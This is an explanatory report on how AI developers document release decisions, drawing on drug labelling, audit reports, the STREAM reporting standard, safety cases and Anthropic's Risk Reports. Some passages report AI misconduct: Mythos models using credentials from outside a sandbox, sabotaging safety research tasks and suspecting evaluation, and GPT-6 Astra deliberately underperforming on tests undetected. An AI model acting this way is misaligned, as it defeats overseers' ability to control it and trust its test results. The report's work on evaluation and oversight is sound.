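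Under a 2006 rule, the US Food and Drug Administration requires the labels of newer prescription drugs to open with a summary called Highlights. It is meant to fit on about half a page, not counting the boxed warning that some drugs carry for their most serious dangers. The headings are fixed, each entry gives the number of the section with the details, and a list of recent major changes shows doctors what to reread. The manufacturer drafts the label, but the agency has to approve it before the drug goes on sale.

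An approved drug's label can omit important facts. Schwartz and Woloshin (2009), in *Lost in Transmission*, compared the FDA's internal reviews with what doctors could read. In the longest trial of the sleeping pill Lunesta, patients taking the drug fell asleep 15 minutes faster and slept 37 minutes longer than those on a placebo. On average, they still met the criteria for insomnia and reported no clinically meaningful improvement in alertness the next day. The FDA's reviewers knew this, but the label did not mention it. The highlights at the front of a label can only condense what the full label contains, so a summary of an AI developer's card would also omit any result that the developer left out of the body.

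The best evidence that a front page can improve decisions comes from research on drug information for patients. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, gave some people a one-page table showing the benefits and side effects of two heartburn drugs in numbers, and gave others the usual small print from the drugs' advertisements. Among those given the table, 68% chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of the others. These were ordinary adults making a simple choice, and a specialist reading a weapons evaluation might gain much less. But the improvement was large and came from numbers that readers could compare directly.

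In auditing, an outsider writes the summary of difficulties. Auditors in many countries must describe "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in their audit of a company's accounts. The American version, "critical audit matters", applied to the largest companies from 2019. It covers matters that relate to material accounts and required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. The auditor explains why each matter was hard and how the audit dealt with it, and refers the reader to the relevant accounts.

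Researchers disagree about whether longer audit reports help. Reid, Carcello, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs*, found that companies' reporting improved after the United Kingdom introduced them, with no clear rise in fees. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza, Tatum and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom*, studied the same reform and found no significant effect on investors' reactions, fees or audit quality. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023), in *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, suggest that investors responded weakly because they already knew about most of the risks from other sources. An official reading a new AI model's file usually has fewer other sources, so the same kind of statement might be more useful there.

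*The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report* (Sirois, Bédard and Bera, 2018) reports an eye-tracking study. Participants whose audit report named key matters reached the related notes in the accounts sooner and paid them more attention. When the report named several, they paid less attention to everything else. A decision summary would probably have the same two effects on a reviewer. The developer should therefore not have full discretion over what goes into it, and the reviewer should reserve some hours for pages it does not mention.

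### What favorable wording does to experts

A summary can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by stressing a minor improvement when the trial's main result showed no clear benefit. In a 2010 study of 72 trials with such results, Boutron and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts.

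Boutron, Altman, Hopewell and colleagues (2014) then tested the effect of spin in the SPIIN randomized trial. They took published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant and whose conclusions contained spin, and rewrote each one without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, many of whom had run trials, to read one abstract, half with spin and half without. Each clinician then rated how beneficial the treatment was from 0 to 10.

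The clinicians who read texts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35. The effect is modest and the interval comes close to zero, but the conclusion shifted the judgment of trained readers who had only a short text to read. They also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong and still rated the treatment higher. Jin and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake with long reports.

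Clinicians who read abstracts with spin were 0.77 points more interested in seeing the full article. That interest offers some protection if they have time to read it, but an official with a launch the same day may not have time.

The same thing can happen in AI summaries. Help Net Security reports that in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A developer could accurately report this fall at the top of a summary. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. If the document mentioned the suspicion several pages after the 3.1% figure, a reader would probably find the figure too reassuring.

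### Who should write it

The developer knows the file best and can finish a summary by launch day, but it wants approval. The researchers who ran the cancer trials wrote their own abstracts, and many chose favorable wording. An auditor has less reason to do so but sees the material later and may not see all of it. Illinois's yearly audits, for example, will often come months after a release. A regulator could write or approve the summary, as the Food and Drug Administration approves Highlights, if it had the file and enough staff before the model went on sale. The AI Office may receive a Model Report on the day of release, so for now it could not do this for every model.

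The most workable division of labor is for the regulator to set the questions, the developer to answer them, and a named senior person at the developer to sign. Outside testers should add a few sentences that the developer cannot edit, so that readers get the testers' views in their own words. In its summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that METR's tests of AI research ability produced findings "consistent with this assessment". METR may well agree, but the wording is Anthropic's.

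The dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 had reached Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows what a separate statement could add. METR repeated its estimate for a later internal model 100 times with varied data, and 32 of the results were at or above the threshold of double speed, according to thezvi. One line from METR with those figures would let a reviewer see how close the judgment was, and a second could explain how far an estimate for one model applies to another.

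Anthropic also publishes Claude's review of the company's assessment, starting on page 93 of the Fable 5.1 card. The review may catch errors, but it is not independent evidence in Anthropic's favor, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

The summary should have to include some items because a developer under pressure would leave them out. The most important are all results beyond the developer's own limits, each listed with its limit and before any favorable result. If there are none, the developer should have to write "none", which an auditor can check and a regulator can punish if it is false. The developer should also list the planned tests it did not run and give its main reason for doubting the tests it did run.

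The summary should also say what evidence would have led to a different decision. Reviewing the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi asks what biological or cyber results would have changed Anthropic's mind and where the threshold will be next time, even though he thinks most of the company's decisions are good. Unless a developer writes down the answer in advance, it can interpret each slightly higher score as not quite high enough.

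Developers may object that a first page of failures will frighten readers who lack context. The summary can address this by including the developer's reply next to each failure, provided the reply does not replace the number reported for that failure.

### Model M on one page

Writing a decision summary for the invented filing requires a few more details. Suppose the developer wants to release Model M to the public, has not repaired the safeguards since the experts' test, and relies on monitoring users' accounts to catch attackers. Suppose also that an outside laboratory has looked at the file.

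| Item | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision requested | Public release of the final version of Model M with its current safeguards | p. 6 |
| Results beyond our limits | Experts got past the safeguards in 12 of 50 attempts, or 24% (95% interval: 14% to 37%). Our limit is 10%. | p. 214 |
| Repairs since the test | None. We have not tested again. | p. 219 |
| Why we still propose release | We expect account monitoring to stop repeat attackers. We have not measured how often it does. | p. 226 |
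| Main doubt about the test | Each expert had two days. A determined attacker could take longer. | p. 212 |
| Planned tests not run | Expert attacks in languages other than English | p. 221 |
| Outside laboratory's statement | "We would not expect monitoring to stop an attacker who opens new accounts." | p. 240 |
| What would change our request | A test in which monitoring missed more than one attacker in ten | p. 228 |
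| Broader results | The model refused 98% of 4,000 harmful prompts and failed on 80. | p. 31 |
| Signed | Head of safety, with date | |

The 24% figure now appears on the second line instead of page 214, next to a limit that the reviewer might otherwise have had to look up in the framework. The 98% figure remains because it is relevant to ordinary use, but it no longer comes first. A reviewer who starts at the beginning would now see the failure almost immediately and know what to ask for, such as a repair and a second test before release, or a release limited to vetted users until the developer has measured the monitoring.

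The page may also give the developer a strong reason to repair the safeguards before filing, because its head of safety has to sign a request for release directly above "24%", "limit 10%" and "none".

The experts' methods, the records of their 50 attempts, the 4,000 prompts and the capability scores stay in the body of the file. The developer can remove the attack methods from the public version and leave the front page unchanged, because nothing on it would help an attacker much. A reviewer who wants to check whether 12 of 50 is the right count, or whether the experts were skilled, still has to turn to page 214.

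## Evaluation appendices a reviewer can check

An evaluation appendix should let a reviewer work out what a test result means and how far to rely on it. The developer reports on Model M's front page that experts got past the safeguards in 24% of attempts. The meaning of that figure depends on whether the experts were virologists or students, whether they attacked the version the developer wants to release or an earlier one, and whether a "success" was a full recipe or a single forbidden sentence.

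To judge a result, a reviewer has to know which threat the test relates to and what score would have counted as evidence for or against danger. The reviewer also needs the test items and scoring rules, the exact version of the model with its safeguards, and an account of how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. The score should come with a margin of error, a comparison with human performance on the same test, and the developer's interpretation.

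McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned these needs into a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups and applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

### The six groups of STREAM criteria

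The three criteria on threat relevance cover the test's purpose. The developer describes the kind of attacker, the weapon and the model ability that would help them, and includes a sample question with an answer, redacted if necessary. It also states which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those ranges before running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a multiple-choice score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would call for more testing.

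Nine criteria cover how the test is built and graded, including the number of questions, the answer format and who wrote the answer key. Three of the nine apply if humans grade the test, and another three apply if an AI does. The identity of an AI grader matters because research cited in the standard found that AI graders can recognize models from their own family and score them more favorably.

The next three criteria concern elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full abilities. A model may score low because it is weak, because it refused to answer, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, so the developer has to name the version tested, list the active safeguards, and describe the prompts, tools and time limits. Removing the safeguards does not always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological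 tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that stops a model refusing also makes it less capable.

Three performance criteria require average or best scores, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under other testing conditions. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but reaches 63.7% with extra software around it, a higher resource limit and the best of five answers. A developer that published only the lower figure would understate what a patient user could get from the model.

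Scores also need a baseline, which five criteria cover. If people took the test, the developer states how many there were, their qualifications, how much time and help they had, and how well they did. If nobody took it, the developer explains why and offers another comparison. Poorly motivated experts can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing each model only with the last one can make it look less dangerous, because every step looks small while the absolute level keeps rising.

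The last five criteria cover interpretation, and a developer can meet them once for all its tests. It must state its conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, how the model might improve over the next few months, and any notable disagreement among its staff. It must also disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A reviewer who learned that the team had two days would reasonably trust the conclusion less, even if every score were correct.

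### Grades, attestations and the template

A file earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a whole point for meeting its fuller requirement. McCaslin and colleagues consider a file open to independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion that applies. Under this strict rule, a developer can't make up for an undisclosed model version with a thorough account of how it recruited graders.

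The information also has to be in the model report. If a benchmark's paper includes experts' scores but the developer leaves them out of the report, the developer gets no credit for the baseline. This rule makes the report a little longer but keeps the information in one place.

A developer may withhold details that would help an attacker, without losing marks, if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government testing institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. Model M's developer could do this for the experts' attack methods. The independent party should state what it checked, because a reviewer learns much more from knowing that it tried the methods and they worked as described than from knowing only that it saw them.

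To save developers work, the standard includes a three-page template of sentences and tables to complete. The developer fills in one part once, covering the threats, model versions, usual elicitation methods and overall conclusions, and then fills in the other part for each test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a bad test by describing it perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They also caution that the criteria are insufficient for red-teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards, and for studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Model M's expert test is red-teaming, so its appendix would also need details such as the experts' instructions and the rule for deciding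 when an attack had succeeded.

### Three system cards graded

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the alternatives together, which left 23 criteria. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards for some test, and 8 of those 16 were fully met. No card met the other 7, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

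Scores for individual tests were lower than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, although its card was almost four times as long as OpenAI's. Google met at most 5 of 19, but it was the only one of the three to give labelled confidence intervals for a virology test they all used.

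Two of the omissions could have changed a reader's view of the model. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

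OpenAI used an easier format of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was hardly concealment. But a reviewer who didn't know how much the format mattered would have missed the improvement.

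All three graders helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could disagree with some of their grades. To reduce the risk of error, they had two people grade most tests separately, settled differences as a group and sent the results to the companies for comment. They chose cards that were unusually detailed for their time, so a typical card from spring 2025 would probably have done worse. They were still using version 1 of STREAM in October 2025, and no later version seems to have appeared. No one seems to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 card either, so it is unclear whether this year's much longer cards describe individual tests any better.

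### Who did the testing

A developer could meet all the STREAM criteria without revealing that it chose the tester from several candidates, paid for the work and kept a veto over publication. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this kind of context. Its checklist covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. Under each heading, the testers should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

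Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the testers examined (1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15). Only 3 of the 20 disclosed anything about how the organization chose its testers, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those 3 mostly described the people who supplied human baselines rather than the main testers.

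None of the reports explained which conditions would make its findings out of date. Staufer and colleagues call these obsolescence criteria, and their examples include substantial retraining and a change in how people use the system. STREAM asks how the tested version differs from the released one, but a reviewer also needs to know which later changes would invalidate the result. For Model M, the developer could write that the 24% figure no longer applies once it retrains the safeguards, and that it will then repeat the test.

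The EU Code requires part of this context. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the developer must describe in the Model Report the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside evaluators. It may instead arrange for the outside evaluators to send their part directly to the AI Office, so they can describe a short deadline or a restricted version of the model in their own words.

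A reviewer would do best to use both lists, because STREAM is better for checking whether a score measures what it appears to measure, and Audit Cards for checking whether the testers had the freedom and resources to find problems.

### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Outsiders cannot always rerun a test, even when it is fully documented. Simula, a Norwegian research organization, examined Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Anthropic had obtained some of them using its own testing software and scoring methods, very large computing budgets, or settings that it did not offer to the public.

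This doesn't show that the results were wrong. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than the other two companies about comparisons between models and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. In a safety review, high capability scores are also less suspect than low scores on dangerous abilities or high scores on good behavior, because a developer that inflated its capability scores would make its model look more dangerous.

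Simula's more serious complaint was that Anthropic had reported declines in some safety measures quietly, under a reassuring headline. These included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. This finding needed to be in the summary, and a better appendix would not have helped much because the card already included it.

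Simula also criticized a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This makes outside checks harder, because a researcher who repeated a test and got a lower score could not tell whether the original score was too high or the safeguard had lowered the new one.

Small labelling errors can cause similar confusion. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that named Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected the setting listed for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone who tried to repeat that result before the correction would have used the wrong setting.

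Outsiders can still check a test they can't repeat in full. A government institute with special access may be able to run part of it, and a reviewer with the original records can recount the successes or regrade some answers. Rerunning Model M's expert test would require several specialists, but a reviewer could recount its 50 attempts from the records alone.

### Twelve successes in 50 attempts

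The 95% interval on Model M's front page, 14% to 37%, is a Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions. It includes every true rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. With *n* attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the true rate were 10%, the standard error for 50 attempts would be 4.2 percentage points. The observed 24% is 14 points away, or 3.3 standard errors, so the interval excludes 10%.

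The same calculation shows why a percentage without the number of attempts is of little use.

| Successful attacks | Rate | 95% interval | Compared with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% | Above it |
| 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% | Unclear |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% | Unclear, by a small margin |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% | Below it |

A developer with 3 successes in 12 attempts could plausibly argue that the true rate was within the limit, although its observed rate was slightly higher than Model M's. Showing that a model meets the limit also takes a large sample. In a test of 50 attempts, even one success puts the upper end of the interval just above 10%, so the developer could claim at this confidence level to have met its limit only if every attack failed. A developer that means to enforce a 10% limit should therefore plan a larger test or state in advance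 how it will treat an unclear result.

The interval is also valid only if the attempts were independent, and they may not have been. Suppose ten experts made five attempts each, and three of them accounted for all 12 successes. Those three would have succeeded in 80% of their 15 attempts. The Wilson interval would then be too narrow for experts in general. More importantly, the safeguards would offer little protection against anyone with the right skill, which readers couldn't tell from the overall 24%. The appendix should give the results for each expert, identified by a number if privacy requires it.

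### What five random samples can show

The EU Code sets a minimum of five random samples per evaluation, partly so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Whether five are enough depends on how many of the records contain what the official is looking for. If 12 of Model M's 50 records contain a successful attack, the chance that five random draws miss all of them is 38/50 × 37/49 × 36/48 × 35/47 × 34/46, or about 24%.

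| Records with the problem, out of 50 | Chance that five random draws include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 12 | 76% |
| 25 | 97% |

Random samples are good at exposing common faults but poor at finding rare failures. If the grader misjudged half of the attempts, or the test software often crashed, an official who read five records carefully would almost certainly notice. But in the broader test, where the model failed on 80 of 4,000 prompts, five randomly chosen records would include a failure only about 10% of the time. An official would need to read nearly 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

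Five samples are too few to estimate a rate, because one success among five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%. The official should use the samples to check what kind of test the developer ran, and use the full count to estimate the rate.

The rule in Measure 7.3 does not say how a developer must draw the samples. A dishonest developer could keep drawing until it got five harmless records, which for Model M would take about four tries on average. The AI Office could prevent this by having the developer number its records before filing and then picking which numbered records to sample. The developer must already supply a sufficiently large number of further random samples if the Office asks, so the Office could pick the records when it makes that request.

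The developer must also provide any trajectory (the step-by-step record of what a model did in a task) that materially informs the understanding of a risk. A chosen transcript can show in full a rare but alarming event that random draws would usually miss. If one of Model M's experts obtained a complete recipe, the official should read that exchange. But chosen transcripts don't show how often such things happen, and the developer chooses them, so a striking example of good behavior proves very little.

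With full logs, a reviewer can check how the developer counted successful and failed attacks. Suppose the logs show that the test software crashed in 10 of the 50 attempts and the developer recorded those as failed attacks. Excluding the crashes would raise the success rate from 12 of 50 (24%) to 12 of 40 (30%). A reviewer could also find attempts that narrowly failed, or problems that nobody thought to look for. But logs do not show what a more skilled attacker would have achieved, and they help only if the developer kept all of them.

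*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a format for archiving complete runs of AI agents. It requires a list of the rules behind each reported number and a record of what each rule leaves out. Software can list the data fields that a calculation ignored, but the researchers have to declare less obvious losses, such as a summary that erases the timing of events. A validator can detect later changes by comparing the files with digital fingerprints, but it cannot detect a run that the developer never archived.

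### Main text, appendix and data room

All this detail could make the flooding worse. If each of Model M's 50 attempts left 40 pages of records, the test's logs would fill 2,000 pages, and a reviewer spending five minutes per page would need about 167 hours. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough reports also burdens auditors who already have few resources, especially in small organizations. The experts they interviewed said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, so most of the detail would be wasted on them.

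The description of a test is much shorter than its records. If the shared part of a STREAM-style template takes two pages and each test takes two more, a developer can document 20 tests in 42 pages. A reviewer can read that in three and a half hours. The logs can stay in a data room, a secure store of records that reviewers may search on request.

| Place | What belongs there for Model M's expert test |
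|---|---|
| Main text | The 24%, its interval, the 10% limit, the version tested, the developer's conclusion and a page reference |
| Appendix | The completed template, results for each expert, five random samples and any transcript that affects the risk assessment, with dangerous details removed |
| Data room | All 50 logs, the attack methods, the full prompts, the graders' notes and the scoring software |

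A developer could also bury a decisive risk in a data room, so any finding there that could change the decision should also appear in the main text. STREAM's rule against relying on other documents supports this. The developer should also list the data room's contents in the appendix, with the number of runs for each test, and freeze the records before filing. Otherwise a reviewer could not tell whether a run was missing. The reviewer also needs access to the data room before the decision.

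Nobody has yet shown that this arrangement, or any of the new reporting formats, helps reviewers find more risks. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes short standardized evaluation reports, says that its usefulness still needs testing and recommends that studies measure both reporting effort and readers' comprehension. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project, collects published benchmark results in a common interface. If an institute ran a trial with known failures planted in files of different lengths, it could also test formats by giving some reviewers completed templates and others an ordinary system card with the same results.

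## Safety cases: documents built as arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card reports what a developer's testers found, usually subject by subject, and may not show which results the release depended on. In a safety case, the developer states a conclusion first, such as "releasing this model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack", and then has to explain how its findings support it, so a reader should be able to identify those results.

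Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on adapting them to AI. Engineers in industries that use safety cases start the case when they start developing a system and revise it until they retire the system.

AI developers rarely call their release documents safety cases, but Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that they use them as such. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, one of the eight documents studied, came close to the form. It described the risk before safeguards, then the safeguards, then the remaining risk. Samadi also warns that a document as comprehensive as Meta's can make readers confident before they understand its limits.

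### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a sample argument about cyberattacks for developers to adapt. A developer uses it to argue that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues call an inability argument. The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence.

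The claim at the top of a safety case is usually too broad to test, so the developer breaks it down, mostly in one of two ways. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for example by listing the main kinds of cyberattack and arguing that the model poses no unacceptable risk in any of them. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. For instance, "the model is bad at finding security flaws" might become "the model fails this set of flaw-finding tasks".

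Each of these steps relies on an assumption. A decomposition works only if the parts cover everything that matters, and a substitution works only if the test resembles the real situation. The developer writes the assumption beside the step as a "side-claim", which a reviewer can dispute. The breakdown stops at claims specific enough to settle with evidence such as a test score, an expert's opinion or an independent review.

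A defeater is a stated reason why the evidence may not support a claim, and the developer attaches it to the claim it threatens. In the template, one defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model does badly on. This defeater is attached to the claim that the tasks are adequate, and outside validation of the tasks would help answer it. If the developer put the same worry in a general section on limitations, the reader would have to work out which conclusions it weakened.

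### From a test score to a conclusion

One branch of the cyber template concerns a person with some technical skill but no hacking expertise. The developer argues that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

| Claim | Support the developer needs | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
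| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Arguments covering both familiar and novel attacks | Novel attacks could do harm faster than anyone can respond |
| It cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Expert analysis of who might attack, how and what | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Its scores on the test tasks are below the apprentice threshold | Experiments or expert opinion showing that the tasks and threshold are realistic | Evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly |
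| The testers drew out its full ability | Records of their methods and an independent review | Attackers may have better data than the testers |

Suppose that apprentices solve 40% of the flaw-finding tasks, so the developer sets the threshold there, and that the model solves 30%. A reviewer then learns that the testers gave the model no tools, and that it solves 45% with a web browser and better instructions. The claim about the scores is false, so the claim about non-experts loses its support, and so does the top-level claim. Good results on other kinds of attack cannot make up for this, because a decomposed claim depends on all of its parts.

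Solving test puzzles is easier than breaking into a power grid, so the model might still be harmless, but the developer no longer has an argument that it is.

The conclusion can also be wrong even if the score stays at 30%. If the apprentices in the experiment were really experienced professionals, the 40% threshold is too high, and a model that scores 30% might already be as good as an apprentice. A system card might show the threshold as a line on a chart, whereas the template requires a separate claim that the threshold is realistic, with its own evidence, so a reviewer knows to ask who the apprentices were.

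Goemans and colleagues admit that they assume some side-claims without evidence, including the claim that they have identified every important way a test could understate a model's ability. They also treat each claim as either true or false, although a developer will be more confident of some than of others. Small doubts add up quickly in a long argument. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are.

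At least one assumption in the template is out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that then-current models could deliberately underperform in tests. GPT-6 Astra can do so undetected when told to, and because it is rated Critical for cyberattack, its developer cannot honestly make an inability argument. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards work everywhere people can use the model.

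### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

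The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. Fuel touching a very hot air duct probably caused the accident. BAE had listed the duct as a hazard, but it was among the 70% of hazards that BAE had left "open" (40%) or "unclassified" (30%). Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete, and that QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

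The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, and the safety case became mere paperwork. An unresolved hazard that could destroy the aircraft should have stopped anyone from concluding that it was safe.

In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military's whole safety-case regime had lost its way. Its faults, he said, included "bureaucratic length", obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from operators. His review had recommended that future cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that he wanted organizations to write their cases in-house. He also wanted to rename them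 "Risk Cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the military aviation regulator, UK MAA (2014).

AI developers already write most of their safety documents in-house, but they can still make the "safe anyway" assumption. A company whose last five models caused no disaster will tend to expect the same of the sixth.

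### Leveson's objection and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that setting out to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because people will look for evidence that it is safe and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe, and she complained that safety cases had spread with little evidence that they worked better than the alternatives.

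Defenders of safety cases can reply that the same bias affects any safety document written by the developer. In a system card, it influences the choice of tests and the wording of results, where it is hard to spot, while a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. This is a good reply if a critic has time to read the argument, but the Nimrod safety case had no such critic.

Another reply, proposed by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), is that writers should gain confidence in a claim only by listing reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and eliminating them. A case that listed ten defeaters and answered eight would show the reader its two remaining weaknesses. But the writer chooses the defeaters and can fill the list with easy ones. Goemans and colleagues say that work on AI safety cases still needs a more systematic way to find defeaters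 and rank their importance.

The most convincing reply is to give somebody else the job of attacking the argument. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have started to do this.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's framework has called for regular Risk Reports since February 2026. Each report describes how a catastrophe could happen, the safeguards against it and the evidence for Anthropic's risk ratings, and reviews past decisions. Anthropic says it will work towards comprehensive outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi regards these promises as a plan rather than a commitment because the company can change them at any time.

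METR has reviewed several of these arguments with access to non-public material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but asked for more analysis in places. It was harsher about the first Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

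That verdict would be hard to reach about a system card, which may contain no argument to reject. METR only had to show that Anthropic had not demonstrated that the risk was low, without proving that it was high. The criticism seems to have had some effect, since METR published an updated review (METR, 2026) that anticipated changes to the public report.

METR reviewed the argument on research automation, but a serious fault elsewhere went unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that about 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. A setting meant for Anthropic's own staff had switched off the filters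 and the logging, so the monitoring systems recorded nothing.

In its February report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk. It wrongly assumed that it had covered every place where people used its models, an assumption that the cyber template would class as a side-claim. A reviewer could have checked all the evidence in the report without discovering the problem.

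Anthropic disclosed the fault in its August report. It had used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from its own teams, but no clear malicious use. Anthropic acknowledged that discovering the fault made other unknown problems more likely, which amounts to a defeater for every claim of complete coverage in the report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low".

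At 186 pages, the August report is too long to be "succinct" in Haddon-Cave's sense. But thezvi, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, was impressed in *Anthropic Risk Report* by how much bad news Anthropic volunteered. Anthropic also changed its threshold for biological weapons. According to iXBT, the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that can stand in for scarce human experts. Anyone comparing the conclusions of two reports therefore has to check that both use the same threshold.

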